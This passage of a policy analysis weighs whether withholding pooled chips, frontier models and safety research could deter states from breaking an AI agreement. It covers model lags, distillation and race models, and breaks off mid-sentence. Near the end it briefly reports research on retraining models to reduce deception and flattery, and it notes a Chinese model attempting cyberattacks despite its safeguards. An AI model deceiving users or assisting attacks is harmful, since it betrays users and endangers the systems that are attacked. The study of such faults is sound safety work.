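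Beijing may also have thought the chips were not good enough. That is plausible for the H20, which Nvidia had weakened on purpose, but less so for the H200. Still, by 2026 Nvidia was selling much faster chips elsewhere, and Chinese officials might have been holding out for those.

A fourth possibility is that officials suspected American chips of containing hidden tracking or shut-off functions. If that had been their main worry, they would presumably have cracked down on smuggled Nvidia chips too, but Epoch notes that selling them is not illegal in China. Smuggled and rented chips may have made it easier to refuse the official ones, because companies that badly needed American compute could get some of it anyway. If Beijing approves the H200 after the November rule cuts off its companies' rented chips, its earlier reluctance probably had a lot to do with having alternatives.

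Of the possible reasons for Beijing's hesitation over the H200, protecting Huawei and fear of another cut-off fit the evidence best, and both would also make a compute pool less attractive to China. A chip that a Chinese company buys and installs in China keeps working if relations sour, but the host of a shared cluster can cut off access at once. A pool would therefore make China more dependent than buying the H200 would. Beijing might be more willing to accept a pool that put chips on Chinese soil, but the other members could not take those chips back and could only stop sending more.

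Beijing and Chinese companies view access to American chips differently. Moonshot looked for American chips in Europe while the government was holding up imports. Companies that relied on a pool of computing power might lobby Beijing to stay in it, but Chinese companies have not been able to get the H200 chip deals approved quickly.

### The United Arab Emirates as an example of a dependent state

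The United Arab Emirates has money, energy and land for data centres but does not make advanced chips. Under plans announced in 2025, the Emirati company G42 would build a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and operate it with several American companies. The campus would include a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. In its list of large AI clusters, Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cluster would have the computing power of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the full campus that of 20 million.

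If the United States expelled the Emirates from an agreement before the chips arrived, the Emirates could still put up the buildings and power plants but would have to find other chips. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would fill about a third of the 1-gigawatt cluster, or 4 percent of the campus. If Huawei kept producing at that rate and sold the Emirates a tenth of its output, filling the cluster would take 28 years. Huawei will make more chips in future, but it cannot meet demand in China and has little reason to put a foreign customer first.

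If the expulsion came instead after the cluster was running, the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi. The government might be able to keep them, but it would lose the American companies' help in running them and would get no new chips. If the rest of the world's compute kept growing 3.3 times a year, the cluster's share would fall to 30 percent of its original level after one year and to 9 percent after two. For a country that wants to be a major AI power, the loss would at first grow with time.

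However, only part of the cluster's computing power would serve the Emirates, since Epoch lists American companies as well as G42 among the campus's expected users. Those companies would also lose computing power if the Emirates were expelled, and might well object.

A dependent state can also lose chips without breaking any agreement. The November rule required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because American officials feared that chips were leaking from those countries to China. If the United States restricts a country's supply for its own reasons, that country has less to gain by keeping to the rules of a pool, and the threat of exclusion is less likely to deter it from breaking them.

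States in this position will look for ways out of it. An American plan would have sorted countries into tiers of access to chips. Harithas (2025), writing about the plan for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called it naive to expect well-funded states to accept permanent dependence. They might try to move up a tier, drift towards China or form a bloc of their own. The United States never enforced the plan and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, but these states still face the same choices. Huawei's shortage makes China a poor alternative supplier of chips for the next few years, and a bloc of buyers would still need a supplier.

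European countries are less exposed than the Emirates, partly because they make machines that chip factories need. The EU has under 5 percent of the world's AI compute, according to *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), the bank MUFG's chart of Epoch data. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that an ambitious strategy could move about 9 percentage points of the world total from the United States to Europe and 1.5 from China, enough to roughly triple the EU's present share. Europe would do this by attracting investment and bargaining with its place in the supply chain, without joining a pool from which it could be expelled. But much of the new compute would run on American-made chips, so Washington could still threaten to stop future deliveries.

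## What access to shared frontier models is worth, and how fast substitutes appear

A country with few chips can still use models that others have trained. Suppose an agreement gave its members access to the best American model, and one member lost that access. It could switch to the best model it could buy, download or build itself, so access to the shared model is worth only the difference in value between the two models.

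The United States would lose almost nothing by this measure. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from an American developer, so the country would usually still have the same model if sharing ended. How much China and dependent states would lose depends on the terms of access and on how far behind their alternatives are.

### Terms that raise or lower the value

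Members could share a general model or only narrow ones for particular tasks, such as designing drugs or finding flaws in software. A supplier can more easily check a narrow model for dangerous abilities, but a government that lost access to one would lose help with only one task.

Members could also share an older model and keep the newest for themselves. Suppose the value of the best model doubles every year and a country's own alternative is eight months behind, which makes it worth 63 percent as much as the best model. Access to the best model would then add 37 percent of that model's value, while access to a four-month-old model would add only 16 percent and access to an eight-month-old model would add nothing. Members who worried about leaks would tend to share older models, which could unintentionally remove most of the deterrent effect of threatening to cut off access.

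Usage limits also lower the value of access. A ministry might prefer an older open-weight model it can run in thousands of copies over a better one that answers a few requests an hour. But limits make it harder for a member to collect the shared model's answers and train its own model on them.

Members could use shared models through an account, which the supplier can close at once, or through a copy of the weights, which nobody can take back. A supplier can record what its account holders ask, so a government would probably keep its military and intelligence work off the service, and exclusion would not disrupt that work. Sharing weights avoids this problem, but a country that already had the current ones would lose nothing on the day it was excluded. The other members could still withhold newer models. If the country's alternatives were eight months behind the frontier, they would match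 its copy after eight months, so sharing weights would delay the full penalty by that long.

### How far behind the alternatives are

For most countries the alternative is an open-weight model, usually a Chinese one. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. For each day, Epoch calculates how long ago the best American model had about the same score as that day's best Chinese model. From 2023 to 2025 this lag averaged seven months, and the shortest was four months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

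Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, open-weight models from all countries were on average only four months behind the best closed ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this average mostly describes the same developers as the one for Chinese models, but it comes from a more lenient test. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When it required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

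Open-weight models may lag closed ones by even more than six months. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that are not public, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Epoch also cannot score models that closed developers have not released.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing centre for AI, estimated a longer lag. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind. CAISI treated models like students and tasks like exam questions. It gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, assumed that the model solves the task with probability

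1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ)),

and looked for the values that best fitted the results. On the scale that CAISI published, 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance.

By DeepSeek's own results, its model matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI's results differ mainly because it used different tests. In mathematics, CAISI also found the models nearly equal, with DeepSeek scoring 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scoring 96 to 100 percent. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a set of hard cybersecurity problems, DeepSeek scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent.

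The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. This objection is stronger against the widening trend than against CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag. CAISI also gave its five subjects equal weight, and a different weighting would have produced a different lag. PortBench is private, so outsiders cannot rerun it, but developers cannot train for it either. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and its finding that DeepSeek does worse on private tests fits Epoch's warning about open-weight models in general.

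In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and many observers concluded that China's lag behind the United States had nearly disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag.

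The lag after K3 depends heavily on the index. Within days of the announcement, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 is particularly good. The ECI covers a wider range and accounts for the difficulty of each test.

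Later results favoured the longer estimate. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 solved about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, while some American models came close to 90 percent. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes tested K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 did so in none.

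The lag therefore seems to be roughly four to eight months for general ability, shorter for some kinds of coding, and longer for cyberattacks and the hardest mathematics. In October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that their company was three to six months behind, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

### Why a 3 percent gap can still be several months

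In the same month, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3 percent, from 15 percent earlier in the year. Chinese models could still be several months behind, because most benchmarks have a maximum score. As the leader approaches that maximum, the follower catches up in points even if it stays just as far behind in time.

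In the following invented example, each country's odds of solving a task triple every four months, and the follower is always six months behind.

| Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 34 |
| 90% | 63% | 27 |
| 99% | 95% | 4 |

The gap in points shrinks by almost 90%, but the follower is still just as far behind in time. A new, harder test would widen the gap in points again.

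The lag in months can also understate the gap in capability. In July the blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was about six months behind, and added that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". If AI progress speeds up, a follower can be fewer months behind even as the capability gap grows. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model eight months behind could complete tasks a quarter as long as the leader's, compared with half as long if the doubling took eight months.

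Measuring the gap between a frontier model and its substitute in months gives a better estimate of what a country would lose through exclusion, if we also know how quickly frontier models are improving. A percentage score is more useful to an office that wants a model for routine letters, since both models may already write them well enough.

### How capabilities spread

AI capabilities spread to people who did not develop them, a process called *diffusion*, by several routes, the simplest of which is open release. Moonshot scheduled the release of K3's weights for 27 July, eleven days after it announced the model. Once the weights are released, a dependent state has the same substitute as China, but it needs chips to run it. If each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up one byte, a single copy fills the memory of 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Losing model access would therefore hurt a country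 more if it also lost pooled compute, because it would have less hardware to run the free model on.

This route also depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their best models. If they stopped, or their government made them stop, states that rely on those models could be left with ones that are years old.

*Distillation* means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve an Alibaba model. The team had to pay for each answer only once. Distillation can't copy everything the stronger model can do, and the researchers warned that developers who rely on it too much will depend on other people's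 breakthroughs.

People disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An American official told Reuters (carried by AsiaOne) that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was only one reason, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. scaling01 notes that Chinese models began to gain on American ones on the Artificial Analysis index between August and October 2025, which might reflect distillation on a larger scale, or how much easier it is to catch up than to lead.

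Cheaper training lets a follower reach a given level of capability with fewer chips. Z.AI says a new design allows its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, to match models three or four times as large, The Business Times reports. But American developers can also use cheaper training and put the savings into larger models. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, so cutting off one or two would not stop the others. Gul's most striking example is Meituan, a food-delivery company that trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

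Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including which ideas failed. Theft can be even faster, because someone who stole a model's weights would have the whole model at once, though not the ability to build the next one. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list espionage and returning staff among the American sources of Chinese capability. They focus on distillation because it may matter a great deal and is comparatively easy to fix.

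In 2026 the United States tightened two of the routes by which China got American capabilities, rented chips and distillation. The government restricted rented chips with its November rule, but it mostly responded to distillation with complaints. Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, and in September American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling on an industrial scale. OpenAI and Anthropic detected suspicious users and cut them off. China, by contrast, supports distillation in a plan for AI in manufacturing that eight of its government agencies issued in January, although the plan does not tell companies to distil American models.

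The blocking seems to work. It helped put Z.AI behind schedule with its next flagship model, and DeepSeek's researchers thought their lag could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. But none of these measures can block access to a model that anyone can download. Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that American policymakers were debating in July whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home. Such a ban would not stop other countries from using them.

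The tightening may not last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice for Washington between making technology deals with China and strictly enforcing US controls, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. Strict controls would at least leave the United States with something to offer in an AI agreement.

### Losing one model or losing every future model

The spread of AI capabilities weakens the threat of exclusion more if members share a single model than if they share each new one. If the shared model is never updated, an excluded state loses less as its alternatives improve, and nothing once they match it. If members keep sharing new models, those models improve along with the excluded state's alternatives, so the state stays the same distance behind.

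Suppose again that the value of the best model doubles every year. A state that is L months behind then loses a share of that value equal to

1 − 2^(−L/12).

The table applies this to a model worth 10 units a year on the day of the exclusion, and leaves out discounting.

| Lag | Share of the best model's value lost | Total loss, one fixed model | Loss over three years, every new model |
|---|---|---|---|
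| 4 months | 21% | 0.4 | 21 |
| 8 months | 37% | 1.3 | 37 |
| 24 months | 75% | 9.2 | 76 |

With a lag of eight months, a state that lost access to a fixed model would lose 1.3 units in total before it caught up. If it lost access to a stream of new models, it would lose 3.7 units a year at first and twice as much a year later, for a total of 37 units over three years.

The erosion rate μ describes well how the loss of a single model shrinks as substitutes appear. When a country loses access to a stream of new models, the frontier's progress cancels this erosion, and the yearly loss keeps growing for as long as the frontier's value does. A promise of all future models is therefore a much stronger deterrent than a gift of today's best one.

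China and dependent states would both be in the upper two rows as long as Chinese developers publish their best models. If those developers stopped, a dependent state might drop to the third row. By the same formula, if DeepSeek's lag grew from 3–6 months to 9 months, the share of value it missed would rise from 16–29 percent to 41 percent.

The lag has been fairly stable, as the calculation requires. Epoch found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months from 2023 to October 2025 and by four months in early 2026. The UK AI Security Institute found that the lag narrowed modestly, from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months more recently, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

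The assumption about value is much less certain. If the value of the best model grew by only 25 percent a year, a country eight months behind would lose 14 percent of that value instead of 37 percent. If value rose as fast as the length of tasks that models can complete, doubling every four months, the country would lose 75 percent. Many users may also find at some point that a cheap model is good enough. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A government that wants AI for tax forms and school lessons would then lose little from exclusion. A government that needs to find flaws in its power grid's software before an attacker does would lose more, because the attacker may have the newer model.

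### What happened when a company held back its best model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview as part of its Project Glasswing, without releasing it to the general public. For a time, countries and companies outside the project lacked access to the model, as a state excluded from shared frontier models would.

On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. It scores 160 on the ECI, close to the 161 that scaling01 derives for Mythos Preview, so a customer who lacked Mythos Preview but could buy Fable had been behind for nine weeks. Chinese developers will need much longer to build an equal. Extending the trend of the best Chinese models, scaling01 estimates that they will reach Mythos Preview's score in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months.

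If the value of frontier models doubles every year, a state two months behind the frontier loses 11 percent of that value, and a state 11 months behind loses 47 percent. Exclusion from shared models would therefore be a weak penalty if companies could keep selling similar models to the excluded state. To strengthen it, governments would have to ban those sales, and their own companies would lose the revenue.

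Fable 5 is a less complete substitute in cybersecurity. The British and American institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for their tests, while the public versions refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks. K3 is weaker at such attacks, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. A government that wants an American model's help with cyberattacks needs special access, so it has more to lose than an ordinary customer.

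Anthropic bars others from training competing models on Claude's answers without its permission. In September it disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude models and linked them to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, The News International reports. This is the best evidence of what companies will do without permission. If the suspicion is right, these companies evidently value the models highly, but they responded to the restriction by getting round it, and a state facing exclusion might do the same.

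The Chinese government's response also suggests that Beijing will not make concessions for something its companies can largely get without them. At the meetings in Chengdu, its officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments. This is weak evidence about an agreement, since the Americans were not offering access in return for better behaviour. If the blocking continues to work and Chinese models fall further behind, an offer of legal access would become more attractive.

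### Diffusion also shortens a defector's lead

Fast diffusion reduces what a defector loses from exclusion, but it also helps the other members catch up with whatever the defector builds. Suppose a state breaks a limit on training, builds a better model than anyone else has, and keeps its lead for L months. The others again miss a share of that model's value equal to 1 − 2^(−L/12). If faster diffusion cut every lag from eight months to four, the defector's loss from exclusion and its advantage over the others would both fall from 37 to 21 percent, which would weaken the temptation to defect as well as the threat of exclusion.

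This holds only if capabilities spread as quickly from the defector as to it, and they might not. A secret defector would not sell its model or publish the weights, so nobody else could download or distil it. The other members would have to rely on their own research, on staff who leave the defector and on spies. Meanwhile, the defector could still download every open-weight model and buy whatever was on sale. Members who want to deter secret defection therefore have a reason to keep some of their best models off the market, even though that would give outsiders more reason to build substitutes.

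Lags from an open race are also a poor guide to progress under an agreement to slow down. tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into those that are homegrown and those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, spying and the use of American models in research. If the American frontier stopped moving, Chinese developers could catch up with it but would then have nothing new to copy. A close rival that defected from a pause would have to advance beyond the frontier on its own, probably more slowly than when it was following the leader. Diffusion does less to limit what the United States could gain by defecting, because it would not lose a model to copy from.

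This all assumes that a lead is worth only what its holder can do with a better model while the lead lasts. If a lead of a few months could secure a permanent advantage, fast diffusion would still weaken the threat of exclusion but would no longer reduce the temptation to defect.

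## Whether joint safety research can be withheld as a penalty

Joint safety research is harder to use as a threat than chips or models, because members of an agreement may want even a defector to keep its AI under control. Arguably, they can't use it as a threat at all. Researchers publish much of their safety work, so outsiders already have it. Withholding the rest would make the defector's AI more dangerous to everyone, including the members who withheld it, so few governments would believe the threat.

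This argument is mostly right about published methods, but it leaves out private knowledge and depends on the assumption that a defector would rather accept more danger than slow down. The United States has also withheld nuclear safety technology from other countries, even though an accident there could have harmed Americans.

### What researchers publish and what they keep

Much safety research is already openly available. Anthropic, for example, publishes its alignment research along with Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test whether another model misbehaves in invented situations. Scientists also work together across borders without waiting for their governments. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with Chinese co-authors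 than with co-authors from any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author. To exclude China from this work, the US government would have to restrict American universities.

Other safety knowledge stays private. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss failures that never reached the press. Developers keep quiet about how they protect their model weights. Tests can also stay private because they lose their value if developers train on the questions, and tests for dangerous abilities may contain information that helps attackers. Some skills are tacit, meaning people learn them by working together and find them hard to write down.

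Members could stop sharing this private knowledge with a defector, which would keep what it already had but miss new incident reports and tests. However, members would be least willing to withhold urgent warnings. If a model in one country bypassed a common safeguard, they would want every developer to fix the weakness, including those in the defecting country. They could keep sending such warnings and withhold staff exchanges, test sets and security advice, which would be a smaller penalty but a more credible threat.

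Even a leading state might value information about a rival. Former American officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The United States can hire more researchers at home, but without such talks it would have to learn about Chinese accidents from spies or the press. Beijing could withdraw this benefit on its own, but it probably wouldn't tell Washington about its worst failures in the first place.

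### A defector could become slower instead of more dangerous

Safety research can make AI more capable as well as safer. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Testers who want to know how much harm a model could do also look for ways to get its best performance, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models.

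Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model the tension between safety and speed. Two states race to build a powerful technology. Each has a research capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is

x − s,

so each unit of safety costs a unit of performance. The state with the higher performance is more likely to win. The winner's technology then works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states.

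Shared research can be represented by letting each unit of safety reduce performance by c units instead of one, which makes performance x − c·s. Suppose a state with capability x = 1 chooses safety s = 0.8, and shared research halves this reduction, so c = 0.5. Its performance is then 0.6. If the other members exclude it and its next models need safety methods it doesn't have, c returns to 1. The state could keep its safety level and let its performance fall to 0.2, or keep its performance and let safety fall to 0.4, which would raise the chance of disaster from 20 to 60 percent if it won.

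If withholding safety research made the state slow down, the penalty would work without endangering anyone. In the race model by Han and colleagues, punishment helped when it slowed careless teams. If the state kept its speed, withholding the research would leave the members worse off.

The choice depends on how the state was using the shared research. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager and others in which a safety breakthrough reaches every developer, but competition pushes them to use it to build more capable systems, so the deployed systems end up as risky as before. This is called *risk compensation*. A developer that lost safety research might do the reverse, giving up the extra performance and keeping its risk about the same.

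A developer that cares little about safety may already be building the most capable system it can. In the model, it can't use a safety improvement to gain more performance, so any improvement makes its system safer, and losing the improvement would make the system more dangerous. Such a developer would also care least about losing access to safety research. The threat is therefore most useful against cautious states, and carrying it out harms the members most when the state being punished is reckless.

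### How much the penalty would hurt the members

The harm to the members also depends on how badly they want to stop the defector from winning. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both states, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − η, where η measures enmity. If the penalty lowers the defector's safety without changing either state's performance, and only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, the state that withheld the research loses 1 − η times as much as the defector. With η = 0.9, a value from their simulations, it loses a tenth as much.

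That penalty would do little harm to the government imposing it, but only because a government with an η of 0.9 considers its rival's safe victory nearly as bad as a disaster. A government that feared a disaster might kill most of its own citizens should use a lower η. With η = 0.5, it would lose half as much from the penalty as the defector.

The loser's technology can also be dangerous, for example if both states test their systems before either wins. In a second version of the model, the overall chance of avoiding disaster depends on both states' safety levels, with a weight of γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's. The table gives the withholding state's loss as a multiple of the defector's, with η = 0.9.

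| Weight of the winner's safety (γ) | Defector has a 20% chance of winning | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Withholding the research can hurt the withholding state more than the defector if the defector is far behind but still able to cause a disaster. The withholding state would probably have won, and a defector without the research is more likely to have an accident that spoils that victory. If the defector will probably win, the penalty hurts the withholding state much less than the defector, even at the same level of enmity.

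Cutting off a leading state may still be unwise. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of the same model, suggests sharing safety knowledge with the leader when the loser can also cause a disaster, because the leader may otherwise neglect safety. A leading state might also already know most of what the other members could withhold, in which case the penalty would barely affect either side.

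### When the United States withheld nuclear safety technology

In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) asks why the United States shared technology for preventing nuclear accidents and unauthorised launches with some countries and withheld it from others. An accidental explosion anywhere would endanger everyone, so every nuclear power seems to have a reason to share such technology.

Ding argues that whether a state shares a technology with another depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. A state can explain a simple device in general terms without revealing much about its weapons. To transfer a complex one, its scientists have to work closely with the recipient's and pass on tacit knowledge, which can expose secrets about both countries' weapons. They will do this only if they have built up trust.

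The study compares four cases. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic idea of permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Relations were terrible, but the early locks were simple enough to describe safely. By the 1990s the technology was much more complex, but American and Russian weapons scientists had come to know each other through joint work, and the two countries cooperated on more sensitive safety and security methods.

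American and Chinese weapons laboratories also began contacts in the 1990s, but trust was weaker and the United States held back its more advanced technology. Accusations of Chinese espionage then ended the contacts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States helped Pakistan with physical security and training but did not hand over its advanced warhead locks.

The cases of China and Pakistan are evidence that a state may withhold safety knowledge even when doing so could hurt itself. But the United States withheld it mainly to protect secrets. It wasn't punishing either country for breaking a nuclear safety agreement, and it didn't offer the technology as a reward for keeping one. The cases are therefore weak evidence about whether threatening to withhold safety knowledge would change a government's behaviour.

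Members could probably stop sharing complex methods as a penalty, because learning those methods requires continued contact, which either side can end. They could not take back a simple idea, just as the Soviet Union could not unlearn the idea of a warhead lock. But they would first have to trust a state enough to start sharing complex methods with it, and the United States and China are far from that level of trust.

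The later history of American and Chinese nuclear cooperation is not encouraging, because China again kept what it had already received when it lost official contact. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that in the 1970s China was a latecomer eager to learn and the United States led every part of the field. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Rivalry has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. A Chinese state agency still runs the centre, and experts from both countries met there in July 2026.

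### Which safety work rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues examine which kinds of AI safety research rivals could do together at acceptable risk. They ask whether the work would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They judge that research on verification and writing common protocols are easier than the other areas. Verification research looks for ways to check claims about AI systems, such as how much compute a developer used to train a model. Common protocols mostly set down what all sides already know. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a rival can use the same computers and software to build dangerous systems. Evaluations are riskier when they involve sensitive subjects such as cyberattacks, and when joint testing gives a rival's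 staff access to the models.

The easier areas offer little to withhold.

| Area | Sharing with a rival | What members could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Easier | Very little, since they want a defector to remain open to inspection |
| Protocols | Easier | A say in future standards |
| Infrastructure | Harder | Use of a shared cluster |
| Evaluations | Harder | New test sets and joint testing |

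A member that lost access to a shared cluster would lose pooled compute, with the same losses already described for chips. Joint testing is easy to stop because it requires the consent of whoever owns the models. It is also hard to start, even between companies in one country. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

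A say in standards could matter more than it seems, because governments and companies often use international standards to advance their own interests, as Bucknall and colleagues note. World Trade Organization rules require members to use international standards instead of domestic ones. Chinese actors largely wrote certain international telecommunications standards, then used this requirement to hold foreign companies in China to them. An excluded state might similarly have to build its AI products to its rivals' specifications to sell them abroad.

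This gives an exporter like China something to lose that it can't download or build at home. The United States has less to lose, because American companies could still set many standards in practice through their products. Excluding either country would also hurt the other members, since a rule for reporting AI accidents is much less useful if a country with many of the largest developers ignores it.

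### Whether a leading state needs other countries' researchers

A leading state would have even less to fear from losing joint research if AI could replace its partners' researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), using ten known faults in AI models, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing ways to retrain a small open model, and building on one another's results.

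The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for the humans, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

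An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher, though this leaves out the cost of chips. The contest also somewhat favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The target models were tiny compared with frontier models, and each fault already had tests that measured success.

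Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, and almost no model did clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers estimated that another researcher would agree with them 77 percent of the time.

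Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way because there are so few pairs. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models were run at low effort without web search. More time might improve both sides' choices, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

Together, the two experiments suggest that a leading state could soon replace much of its partners' routine work on faults it can already measure, but might still want their judgement about which problems matter. Wanting that judgement is a weak reason for the United States to stay in an agreement, because many experienced safety researchers already work there. Its partners are harder to replace in work that depends on their being foreign, such as testing models in other languages or convincing other governments that an American model is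 safe. Chinese officials would have more reason to believe an American safety claim if Chinese researchers had helped to check it.

A dependent state could lose both its foreign colleagues and the models that might replace them. It could instead run agents on open-weight models once those caught up with Claude Opus 4.8, which wouldn't take long if they stay four to eight months behind the frontier. Repeating the August experiment wouldn't require many chips. Each attempt used one H200 for about half an hour, so 150 attempts would take about 75 hours on a single chip. Similar work on a frontier model would need far more compute, as well as access to the model's weights.

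## What a state gains by defecting, and how the size of the lead changes it

The threat of losing shared chips, models and research would deter a state only if the loss outweighed what the state could gain by breaking the agreement. It might gain revenue, military advantage, relief from the agreement's limits, and a better chance of being first to build AI so capable that nobody else could catch up. The last gain is the hardest to measure and probably the largest, and its size depends on how far ahead or behind the state already is.

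### Revenue, weapons, fewer limits and control

Revenue is the easiest gain to measure. In July 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May, and by August OpenAI's was running at over $40 billion, according to Financial Times figures quoted on a weblog (Willison, 2026). But an agreement that limited only new models would leave most of this revenue intact. The same Financial Times story reported that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. A secret defector also couldn't sell its new model without revealing that it had defected.

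Military uses are easier to hide. A government could use a secret model to find flaws in foreign software, sort through intercepted messages or plan the movement of supplies, and its rivals might not notice for months. This advantage would be worth most to a government that expected a confrontation soon.

Relief from the limits is worth less than it might seem, because a pause also saves money and reduces danger. In Gan's example, a secret advance that nobody answers raises a country's payoff by only 0.7. Survival is worth 1 and full control of advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally while both pause. The gain breaks down like this:

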